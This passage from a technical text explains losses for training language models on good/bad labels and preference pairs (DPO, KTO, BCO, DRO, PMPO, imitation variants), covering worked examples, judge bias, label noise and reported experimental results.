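If a model answers a prompt well with probability p, and the labels are accurate, two of its answers get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.1 and 2% at p = 0.01. Labelling eight answers instead of two raises the chance of getting at least one pair with different labels to 8% at p = 0.01. Prompts on which the model almost always fails contribute very little, although these may be the ones developers most want to fix. A prompt with a single labelled answer contributes nothing. Losses for unpaired labels can use such data, but they need a substitute for the cancellation of V(x).

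Pairing a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another would not help, because the thresholds and the prompt baselines would remain in the formula, and the policy would partly learn which prompts are easy.

Making up the missing answer is also risky, as an experiment with simulated robots shows. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) used one set of safe trajectories and one of unsafe trajectories, which rarely passed through exactly the same state. A state corresponds to a prompt here, so the data contained almost no natural pairs. *PREFINE* therefore paired each recorded action with one sampled from the current policy, assuming that the sampled action would be less safe than a recorded safe one and safer than a recorded unsafe one.

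By Verma and colleagues' measure of label noise, a large share of these comparisons had contradictory safety labels. The share fell during training from about 70% to 62% for one robot and from 54% to 38% for another. When they instead took the counterpart from a similar state in the opposite set, where possible, the final shares were higher, at about 75% and 60%. Their method still reduced safety violations by more than 60%, but it also trained the policy to imitate the safe trajectories, and performance collapsed without that training.

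Dropping every prompt that has no discordant pair is a form of data selection, which can change a model's behaviour. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets of about 300,000 example answers, each chosen by a different rule. Models with statistically indistinguishable task accuracy differed sharply in how often they refused, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with users' false claims. The kinds of answers that a rule over-represented predicted the direction of the change. These models learned by imitation and not from pairs, but it is easy to check for over-representation here too, by comparing the length, refusal rate and topics of the retained pairs with those of the full dataset.

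Even a dataset with a discordant pair for every prompt can have poor coverage. Suppose every bad answer to a dangerous request complies with it and every good answer is a flat refusal. The pairs contain no direct evidence about an answer that declines the request and offers safe help instead. The probability that the policy assigns to such an answer depends on how the network generalises.

### Labels that reflect something else

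A judge asked about truthfulness may be more generous to long answers, or to answers with tidy formatting. Let δ be 1 if an answer has such a feature and 0 if not, and let θ be the number of points that the judge unintentionally adds for it. The probability of a good label is then σ(s + θδ − c), and in a discordant pair A is the good one with probability

σ( a − b + θ(δ_A − δ_B) ).

The threshold is gone, but the bias remains whenever only one of the answers has the feature, and DPO treats that bias as quality. The effect on the policy can be much larger than the bias, because a bias of θ multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(θ/β). For θ = 1, this factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

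In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied this formula for ordinary preference pairs. Their analysis also applies to discordant pairs, which have the same form. They trained models on about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators, who tended to favour longer answers. DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens, from 289 to 385, in a model with half a billion parameters, and by 68 tokens in one with 8 billion. Their method, BA-DPO, which fits θ together with the policy, removed 45 to 51% of the increase.

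Some of the remaining length may be justified, since a longer answer is sometimes better. To check this, Ferrara and colleagues compared how accurately the implicit reward predicted new judgements when the answers differed in length and when they did not. For the smaller model, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher when lengths differed after DPO, and at most 2 points higher after BA-DPO. For the larger model, the difference fell from 9 points to between 3 and 5. An existing method with a fixed length penalty removed 77 to 89% of the added tokens but overcorrected, and its implicit reward came to favour shorter answers.

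In a second experiment, they added a signature to every answer and simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women. The reference model used such names half the time. The smaller model used them 96% of the time after DPO and about 55% after BA-DPO.

BA-DPO can correct only for features that developers name in advance. It also cannot determine from the judgements how large the shared bias is. Adding a point to the reward of every long answer and subtracting a point from every annotator's bias towards length leaves all the predicted judgements the same. We can tell from the data which annotators favour length more than others, but not whether they are all biased or long answers really are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as in the reference model, which is the developers' choice and not a finding from the data.

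Even an unbiased judge can produce misleading pairs if two attributes are correlated in the answers. Fu, Hou and colleagues scored a small model's answers to prompts from two datasets in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024), and found correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 between helpfulness and harmlessness. In a discordant pair, the harmless answer will therefore often be the less helpful one. A policy trained on harmlessness alone can learn to be unhelpful unless the dataset also contains answers that are both harmless and helpful.

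### Correcting for wrong labels

In many datasets, a model supplies the judgements. *BarrierSteer* (2026) labels answers as safe or unsafe with a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses different reward models for different attributes and records the answer with the higher score as preferred. Such models make many errors. Fu and colleagues report accuracies of 73% for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness on one dataset, and 78% and 74% on a second.

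Suppose a labeller reverses a fraction ε of preferences at random. The recorded winner is then A with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(a − b).

With ε = 0.25, an answer that is one point better wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, and an uncorrected fit estimates the gap as 0.47 points. Developers can correct this by replacing σ(a − b) in the loss with the whole expression. The correction also limits the influence of pairs that the model confidently ranks in the opposite order, since these are likely to be errors.

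However, an accuracy of 75% does not imply that ε is 0.25, because the human preferences used to measure accuracy are noisy too. If the typical gap between two answers is one point, a labeller that always picks the better answer will agree with people only 73% of the time. Treating all disagreement as the labeller's error would inflate the estimated gaps. Separating the two kinds of noise requires several human judgements of each pair.

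Errors in single labels cause a further problem. Let f be the probability that the labeller records a bad verdict as good, and m the probability that it records a good verdict as bad. Then

P(recorded as good) = f + (1 − f − m) · σ(s − c).

With f = 5%, m = 10% and the same scores of −1 and −2, the better answer wins 70% of discordant pairs at a threshold of −1.5, 68% at a threshold of 0, and 59% at a threshold of 2, so the threshold no longer cancels. At a threshold of 2, truly good verdicts are so rare that more than half of the recorded good verdicts are errors. An exact correction has to use the formula for single labels, which brings back the unknown threshold and prompt baseline that pairing was supposed to remove.

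Errors matter most when one label is rare. Suppose 90% of answers are truly safe and the labeller has the same error rates. Almost half of the answers it labels unsafe are in fact safe, so 48% of the discordant pairs compare two safe answers. If the errors are random, these pairs add only noise.

Developers can estimate f and m by having careful judges relabel a random sample of answers. If the sample contains 200 truly bad answers, an estimate of f = 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the formulas assume that errors are equally likely for all answers with the same true label. A classifier that marks every mention of an overdose as unsafe will penalise warnings as well as instructions, and the policy will learn to avoid the subject. To detect this, developers have to measure error rates separately for different kinds of answers.

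## Training losses for labels without pairs

With only one labelled answer, the prompt baseline V(x) does not cancel. If that answer has a reward of 1, whether training should double its probability or leave it almost unchanged depends on how good the other answers to the prompt are, and the dataset may contain none of them. Methods for unpaired labels differ mainly in what they use for comparison.

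### Imitating the good answers

Filtered imitation does without a point of comparison. It discards the bad answers and trains the model to predict the good ones token by token, just as the model learned to predict ordinary text. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive this method from the goal of making a good answer as probable as possible. They use expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step describes what the reference model's answers would look like without the bad ones:

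q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that are good. The second step trains the policy to imitate q. If the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, the good ones are already samples from q, and the second step amounts to imitating them.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy also approaches q as β approaches zero. Every good answer becomes 1/p(x) times as probable, and the probability of every bad answer falls to zero. Developers can stop training early, but they have no β for choosing a more cautious target.

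If other models wrote the answers, imitation trains the policy to write like those models, and an answer labeled good may be no better than what the policy would have written. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate those answers could make it worse.

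When the feedback is a score, developers can weight each answer by its reward instead of filtering. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two methods are the same. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, use such weights to train models to answer questions in short conversations.

### Tagged imitation

Tagged imitation keeps the bad answers in the training data. Developers attach a "good" or "bad" marker to each answer, and the model learns to predict the answer given the marker. After training, they always supply the "good" marker. The target under that marker is still q, the distribution of good answers, so the bad answers can only help indirectly, by teaching the shared network what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

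A tagged model does contain a comparison, although ordinary generation does not use it. By Bayes' rule, the log of an answer's probability under the "good" marker divided by its probability under the "bad" marker equals

log-odds that this answer is good − log-odds that an average answer to the prompt is good.

*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends tagging to scores. The basic version sorts the training answers by score into five equal-sized bins and gives each bin its own marker. Li and colleagues object that a model prompted with the top marker only learns to reproduce the average quality of the top bin. In their version, each marker means "at least this good", so an answer in the fourth bin is a training example for the fourth marker and every lower one. They also write the goal in plain language, such as a request for a response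 with a non-toxicity score above 0.85.

The method then drops every threshold below the median, because low goals hurt results. With five equal bins, only the thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles remain. The method therefore never trains on the worst 60% of answers and uses the best 20% twice, with different instructions, which makes it closer to filtered imitation than it first appears. With good-or-bad labels, only one threshold is useful, so the method becomes filtered imitation with a fixed instruction in front.

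The instructions still seem to help when scores are available. On Mercury, a benchmark that scores programs for correctness and speed, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 with the full method, 0.65 with ordinary markers and 0.56 after imitating the top quarter of answers. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the network generalising across thresholds, since the answers in the top bin are the same in every version.

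### What bad answers add

Filtering wastes a lot of data when prompts are hard. If a model succeeds one time in ten, nine out of ten labels go unused, even though they show which mistakes the model tends to make.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested how much bad examples help, using 140,000 recorded attempts by a robot arm to stack objects. They trained a network on all the attempts to predict success, then used it to label each action in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Imitating all the recorded actions gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the good ones gave 27. Imitating all the actions while lowering the probability of the bad ones gave 77, and adding extra weight on the good ones raised this to 93. The researchers chose data with few good examples and many bad ones to make the effect large, so the gain would often be smaller elsewhere.

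Minimising the log-probability of a bad answer, the obvious reverse of imitation, goes wrong because a log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum. A language model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability π, the gradient on its raw score is 1 − π, which shrinks to zero as π approaches 1. When training lowers the log-probability, the gradient has the same size but the opposite sign, so training pushes hardest against bad tokens that are already unlikely.

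When training lowers the probability of a token in a bad answer, the gradient raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they are good. The penalty has no limit, and it also applies to the ordinary words and grammar in the bad answer.

### Learning from bad answers alone

Preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO), the method that Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose, limits this pressure with a KL term that follows from the same derivation as filtered imitation. The good answers are what remains when the bad ones are taken away from all the reference model's answers. If b is the share of bad answers, the average of log π over the good ones is therefore proportional to

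(average of log π over all the reference model's answers) − b · (average of log π over the bad ones).

The first average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. Dividing everything by b gives an objective to maximise that contains no good answers:

−(average of log π over bad answers) − (1/b) · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. It becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to an answer the reference model often produces.

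Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the good answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the bad answer C a probability of 0.2. Then b = 0.2, so the exact KL weight is 5. The objective is 2.5 · log π(A) + 1.5 · log π(B) plus a constant, because the two terms for C cancel. The best policy gives A 62.5%, B 37.5% and C 0%, which are the reference model's probabilities after removing C and rescaling. With a KL weight of 10, C keeps a probability of 11%. With any weight below 5, the objective grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero, so training never reaches an optimum.

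The exact weight differs between prompts, but PMPO uses a single value β for all of them. The full objective, again to be maximised, is

α · (average of log π over good answers) − (1 − α) · (average of log π over bad answers) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where α sets the relative importance of good answers. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and on a language model with 2 billion parameters, labelling the better half of each set of samples good and the worse half bad. With b = 0.5, the exact weight for bad labels alone is 2, which is also the value they used by default. On the robot tasks, learning from bad labels alone required a weight above 1, and without the KL term the policy quickly collapsed. Learning from good labels alone worked at every weight they tried, including zero.

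PMPO thus uses the reference model's whole range of answers as its point of comparison. To compute the KL term, developers need to sample answers from that model, but nobody has to judge them.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its point of comparison from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each additional dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows, and a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky's formula raises the size of a gain or loss to a power (0.88 for the median person) and multiplies losses by 2.25.

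Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the money with the log-ratio. Because the power makes training numerically unstable, they use the logistic function σ instead, which also flattens out in both directions. The loss for one answer is

good answer: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

bad answer: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

where z₀ is the reference point and λ_D and λ_U set the weight of good and bad answers. The reference point is the average log-ratio over everything the policy might say, which is KL(π ‖ π_ref). If training makes many answers more probable indiscriminately, z₀ rises as well and the loss for good answers hardly improves.

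Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the data at hand:

1. Take a small batch of labelled answers and compute each log-ratio.
2. Pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt in the batch, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, use zero. The result is z₀ for the whole batch.
3. Compute the loss for each answer according to its label.
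4. Update the policy, treating z₀ as a constant.

KTO estimates its reference point from mismatched answers because people often chose the real answers as clear examples of good or bad writing, which gives those answers unusually large log-ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but add that people's own reference points are biased too, towards whatever they have judged recently.

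With an exact z₀ for each prompt, KTO would compare each answer with the policy's typical answer to the same prompt. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the policy's average reward on the prompt minus V(x). Subtracting this from β times the log-ratio cancels V(x) and leaves the answer's reward minus the average reward. In practice, KTO estimates z₀ from mismatched text and shares it across a batch, so the baseline is no longer specific to the prompt.

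#### Which parts of KTO matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several altered versions of the loss. They tested each resulting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version of the loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.1, λ_D = λ_U = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
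| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| −log σ instead of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| No σ, so the loss never flattens out | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The shape of the loss seems to matter more than the reference point. Removing the reference point z₀ lowered scores by about 4 points on each test, while replacing the S-shaped curve with −log σ lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions and that each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 4-point drop on GSM8K could therefore be due to chance.

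Without z₀, KTO is essentially the same as one of the losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose for preference pairs, APO-zero:

−σ( β · log-ratio of the preferred answer ) + σ( β · log-ratio of the rejected answer ).

Each term in the APO-zero loss contains only one answer, so the loss also works for unpaired labels. It compares the answer's probability under the model with its probability under the reference model, and the log-ratio is zero when the two are equal. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, but lowers the rejected one's further. It is meant for models that already write better than the dataset's preferred answers, and it needs pairs because its loss contains the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

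KTO trained only on good answers performs about as well as filtered imitation. At β = 0.01, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for filtered imitation.

#### What KTO learns from noisy labels

Suppose a judge calls an answer good with probability g. Writing σ for σ(β · (log-ratio − z₀)), the expected KTO loss for that answer is

λ_D · g · (1 − σ) + λ_U · (1 − g) · σ.

This is linear in σ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer's probability up if g is above one half and down if g is below. If two answers earn good labels 27% and 12% of the time, as in the earlier example with scores of −1 and −2, KTO pushes both down, and the loss does not favor the better one.

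Unequal weights move the dividing line to g = λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). When one label is rare, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_D is then at least 10 times λ_U, and the line moves to 9% or lower. At 9%, the line equals the share of good answers in the dataset, so KTO separates answers better than the dataset's average from those that are worse.

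The flat ends of KTO's loss also protect it against some labelling errors. The gradient for one answer is proportional to σ · (1 − σ), which shrinks towards zero when the log-ratio is far from z₀ in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that an answer labelled good but with a very low log-ratio is quite likely to be mislabelled, and KTO ignores it. They concede that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn, and suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce the problem.

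The KTO paper also proves a result about contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to B and 40% prefer B. At the DPO optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 1.5^(1/β) times what it was in the reference model. With β = 0.5, this factor is 2.25, so if the reference model gave B three times as often as A, the trained policy still gives B more often. KTO with equal weights, by contrast, keeps shifting probability towards A at every step.

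It is debatable whether this counts in KTO's favour. The KL penalty is supposed to let a strong prior outweigh a narrow majority, but at β = 0.1 the factor is already 58, so DPO would rarely leave the minority's answer ahead. Under KTO, the majority's answer eventually gets all the probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves note that this way of settling disagreements is unfair under many theories of fairness.

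### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the DPO loss and look for a version that splits into separate terms for the good and the bad answer. Let a be the implicit reward of the good answer and b that of the bad one. For any two numbers,

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b,

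which is greater than 1 + e^(b−a). Taking logarithms gives

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b).

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier to sort items into two classes, with the implicit reward as the classifier's score. Each term on the right contains only one answer, so good and bad answers don't need to come in pairs. Lowering the right side lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

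That upper bound can be far above the DPO loss. If a = 3 and b = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 1.36, almost all of it because the bad answer has a positive implicit reward. Subtracting the same amount δ from both rewards leaves a − b unchanged, so the cross-entropy is still an upper bound. The gap is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. In this example that is δ = 2, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.63.

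Without pairs, δ cannot be different for each pair. BCO, as the method is called, averages the implicit rewards of all good answers and of all bad answers, and uses the midpoint between these two averages. In training, it proceeds as follows:

1. Before training the policy, fit a small classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether its answer is good.
2. For each batch, compute the implicit rewards and update running averages for the good and bad answers. Their midpoint is δ.
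3. Add up −log σ(reward − δ) for the good answers and −w(x) · log σ(δ − reward) for the bad ones, where w(x) is the classifier's probability of "good" divided by its probability of "bad".
4. Update the policy to lower this sum.

Without the weights w(x), this is also the correct way to fit the noisy-threshold model if the judge's threshold minus V(x) is the same for every prompt. Cross-entropy then recovers the log-odds of a good label, not just which side of the line an answer falls on. In the example where answers get good labels 27% and 12% of the time, it recovers the one-point difference between their scores.

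#### Reweighting by prompt

The weights are needed when good and bad answers come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes good essays but bad code, most good labels go to essays and most bad labels to code. Jung and colleagues choose the weights so that the bad answers reflect the same mix of prompts as the good ones.

The weights do more than this derivation suggests. On a prompt with nine good answers and one bad one, the bad answer has a weight of 9. On a prompt with one good answer and nine bad ones, each bad answer has a weight of 1/9. On both prompts, the total weights of good and bad answers are now equal. The optimal reward minus δ becomes

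log-odds that this answer is good − log-odds that an average answer to the prompt is good,

so the small classifier supplies a separate point of comparison for every prompt. This is the comparison hidden in a tagged model. It is not exactly V(x), but it removes most of the difference between easy and hard prompts.

The drawback is that the easy prompt in this example now has nine times the total weight of the hard one. Jung and colleagues also tried applying the inverse weights to the good answers, which favours hard prompts instead. This worked best on one of three datasets, but on another it did worse than no reweighting.

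In the main ablation, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with plain cross-entropy beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.2% of the time. Adding the shift δ raised this to 13.8%, adding only the weights raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. A more direct test used one task whose extra prompts had only good answers and another whose extra prompts had only bad ones. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both good and bad answers, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse than its starting point on the task with extra bad answers, while weighted BCO still improved it.

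*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), published a year after an earlier version, added tests on answers to real users' queries. Annotators had rated these answers on a five-point scale.

### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond and colleagues keep V(x) and train a second network to predict it. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), turns the equation for the optimum into a squared error:

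½ · [ r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log-ratio ]².

The error is zero for every answer if the policy and V(x) are both optimal. Conversely, if the error is zero for every answer that the reference model could give, then π(y|x) must equal π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β) / e^(V/β). Only one value of V(x) makes these probabilities sum to one, so the loss can determine V(x) without pairs of answers.

For each batch, the algorithm updates two networks:

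1. Compute r − V(x) − β · log-ratio for each answer.
2. Change the policy so that the log-ratio moves towards (r − V(x)) / β.
3. Change the second network so that V(x) moves towards r − β · log-ratio.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so V(x) first moves towards the average reward on the prompt, which is the success rate when labels are good or bad. V(x) then rises slightly as the policy improves.

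In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline only makes training less noisy, and a poor baseline does no lasting harm, because the policy being trained generates the answers. With a fixed dataset, a wrong baseline V(x) changes the final policy.

Unlike KTO and BCO, DRO keeps to the correct reward gap of 1 between good and bad answers even when the labels come from a deterministic check, because its loss penalizes a larger gap. With a noisy judge, squared error fits the average label, so DRO's target is the share of good labels rather than the score behind them. For example, an answer labeled good 27% of the time counts as having a reward of 0.27.

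The proof that V(x) is unique requires the dataset to cover every answer the reference model could give. Real datasets cover far fewer, and many have only one answer per prompt. For a single good answer, any value of V(x) gives zero error if the log-ratio is (1 − V(x)) / β. In practice, the second network's ability to generalise from similar prompts determines V(x).

When each prompt has two answers, subtracting one error from the other eliminates V(x) and gives a loss for pairs. Richemond and colleagues also tried a version that drops the second network and subtracts averages over the batch instead. It did better than the reference model but worse than the full method.

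### One baseline or many

Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for treating V(x) as the same for every prompt in a batch. For example, with β = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, the reference model might answer an easy prompt well 90% of the time and a hard prompt well 10% of the time. The shared baseline is then 0.55, the average of the two correct values of V(x).

| | Easy prompt (p = 0.9) | Hard prompt (p = 0.1) |
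|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Correct log-ratio, good answer | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Correct log-ratio, bad answer | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| Log-ratio with a shared baseline, good answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Log-ratio with a shared baseline, bad answer | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Sum of probabilities with a shared baseline | 1.47 | 0.68 |

A good answer should become only 7% more probable on the easy prompt, where good answers are already common, but 2.3 times as probable on the hard prompt. With a shared baseline, both would become 1.6 times as probable, so much of the training would reinforce what the model already does well.

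The last row shows a further problem. The shared baseline's targets add up to more than one on the easy prompt, so no policy can reach them. On the hard prompt they add up to 0.68, so a policy that met them would have to give the remaining 32% of its probability to unlabelled answers.

This example most directly describes DRO with a single V. It also applies roughly to BCO without prompt weights, but KTO needs separate treatment because it has no target log-ratio. Its z₀ estimates a KL divergence, which at the optimum is 0.03 on the easy prompt and 0.07 on the hard one, so it cannot serve as V(x). An error in the reference point also has little effect on KTO early in training, because the gradient's strength, σ · (1 − σ), is 0.25 at the reference point and still 0.24 at a distance of 0.39, the error in the shared baseline here. The gradient is therefore about equally strong for every answer,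 whether the prompt is easy or hard. Richemond and colleagues identify a real fault, but a better estimate of z₀ would do little to fix it.

KTO can be defended on the grounds that labels are sometimes wrong. Wrong labels do the most damage where one label is rare, as on the hard prompt. If the labeller mislabels 10% of answers, half of the apparent successes on that prompt are false, and DRO raises the probability of apparent successes most strongly on hard prompts.

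How much KTO's flat curve helps depends on when the errors occur in training. The table shows how strongly training pushes on an answer labelled good.

| Implicit reward relative to the baseline | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

KTO gives almost no weight to a bad answer mislabelled as good once training on similar answers has made it much less likely, whereas BCO gives such answers the most weight. But at the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, and KTO gives mislabelled answers full weight. At β = 0.1, an answer's probability has to fall by a factor of e^30 to reach the second row. A long text can get there because its log-ratio adds up over several hundred tokens, but this takes a while.

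In Richemond and colleagues' ablation, replacing the separate values with one value per batch lowered DRO's win rate against the reference model from 76.6% to 72.1%. This supports their argument but does not settle it. KTO's best result in the same setting was 67.5%, so about half of DRO's lead must have another source. One possible source is the data, since DRO trained on the original scores while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average.

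Evidence on the flat curve is also mixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that −log σ did much worse than KTO's curve, but Jung and colleagues found that cross-entropy with a shift did better than KTO. KTO may have been undertrained in the second comparison, because Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

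The case for a separate baseline is strong when success rates vary widely between prompts and the labels are reliable, as with unit tests on programming problems. KTO's weaknesses matter less when human labels are noisy and prompts are similar in difficulty.

### Missing and one-sided labels

Sometimes all the labelled answers are good, as in an archive of approved customer-service replies. Developers can then add unlabelled answers from the reference model, some of which will be bad.

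Treating every unlabelled answer as bad can mislabel good ones. Li and colleagues describe this problem in product recommendation, where each training example contains a customer's rating of a single item. Methods based on DPO also need a rejected item, so they draw one at random from the catalogue. The customer may never have seen that item and might have liked it. One such method did worse than plain imitation, which Li and colleagues attribute to these false negatives.

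The losses react differently to this mistake. Suppose only 20% of good answers carry a label and developers count the rest as bad. Even a perfect answer is then labelled good only 20% of the time, which is below KTO's threshold of one half, so KTO would push every answer down unless λ_D were more than four times λ_U. DRO would still rank the answers correctly if the labelled ones were a random sample of the good ones. But the gap between good and bad would shrink from 1 to 0.2, which has the same effect as multiplying β by five.

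A better approach uses the subtraction behind PMPO in reverse. If a share p of the unlabelled answers is good, then for any loss

average over bad answers = (average over unlabelled answers − p · average over good answers) / (1 − p).

Developers can estimate p by judging a small random sample. The labelled answers must also resemble the good answers among the unlabelled ones, which is doubtful if people approved only the most impressive replies. The minus sign also brings back an old problem, because cross-entropy for a bad answer has no upper limit. A policy can therefore lower the total without end by making the labelled good answers ever more probable. KTO avoids this problem because its loss is bounded.

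In agent tasks, the labels may be almost all bad because the agent rarely completes the whole task. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (2026) changes the prompt instead of the label. A second language model reads each finished trajectory and lists the goals the agent achieved. The trajectory then becomes a good example for those goals, and the agent learns by imitating it. For example, if an agent was told to put a clean cup on the shelf but left it in the sink, its trajectory still shows how to find a cup and carry it to the sink.

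Such trajectories often contain detours, so the method leaves out irrelevant actions and gives some examples more weight than others. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, it used a quarter of the dataset and outperformed methods trained on all of it. The method suits tasks in which a failed attempt at one goal can achieve another. It helps little with harmlessness, because instructions for making a poison are a bad answer to any prompt.

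## Which tokens get the credit

The losses for labels and pairs all act on one number per answer, the log-ratio, but a language model can change its answers only by changing the probabilities of single tokens. The two are linked because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = sum over t of log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where y_t is the token in position t and y_<t is the part of the answer before it.

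Every token's term has the same weight in this sum. In DPO, the weight is β · σ(−g), where g is the current gap in implicit reward between the good and the bad answer. At the start of training g is zero, so with β = 0.1 each token of the good answer has a weight of 0.05 and each token of the bad answer −0.05. The loss doesn't mark which token made an answer bad, so that information has to come from comparing answers.

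### Two answers that differ in one word

Suppose a dataset contains this discordant pair:

- Good: "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Melbourne."
- Bad: "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Melbourne."

In the shared opening, the same tokens follow the same text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. The text before the city name is also identical, but the tokens for the name differ. If each name is a single token, the gradient is +0.05 on the model's raw score for "Canberra", −0.05 on the score for "Sydney" and zero on the score for every other token.

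The endings contain the same words after different text, so their training updates do not cancel exactly. Training makes ", not Melbourne" more likely after "Canberra" and less likely after "Sydney". These updates probably still cancel in large part, because the network computes both predictions with the same parameters and from similar text.

If the dataset contained only the bad answer, training would also lower the probability of "The capital of Australia is". Good answers with the same opening would raise it again, so in a large dataset the probabilities of words that are equally common in good and bad answers change little overall. The probabilities of predictable words also change less because the gradient contains the factor 1 − π.

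### DPO as a value function

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) go further by proving that the token log-ratios of an ideal DPO-trained model have a definite meaning. They assume that an answer's quality is the sum of token-level rewards, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to these sums, and that the policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They also require both answers in a pair to start from the same prompt and run to their end.

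The argument extends the prompt baseline V(x) to partial answers. Let V(s) be the highest value that the objective can still reach from the partial answer s, with V = 0 once the answer is finished. At the optimum, each token then satisfies

β · (token's log-ratio) = token's reward + V(after the token) − V(before it).

Summing this over the whole answer cancels every intermediate V, because each occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. That leaves the total reward minus V(x), which gives the equation DPO started from. A policy that fits whole answers perfectly therefore also contains a value for every partial answer. In reinforcement learning terms, a token's log-ratio times β is its advantage, and the model's raw scores are a Q-function, which gives the total future value of each possible next token.

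When the only reward is a 0/1 label at the end, a token's implicit reward is the change in V from before the token to after it. If the reference model would complete a partial answer and get a label of 1 with probability p, then V = β · log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) for that partial answer, the same formula as for a whole prompt.

Suppose the reference model writes "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally often. After "Canberra" it finishes with a good answer 90% of the time, and after "Sydney" 10% of the time, because it sometimes corrects itself. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy has these implicit rewards:

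| Part of the answer | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | 0 | 0 |
| The city | +0.238 | −0.470 |
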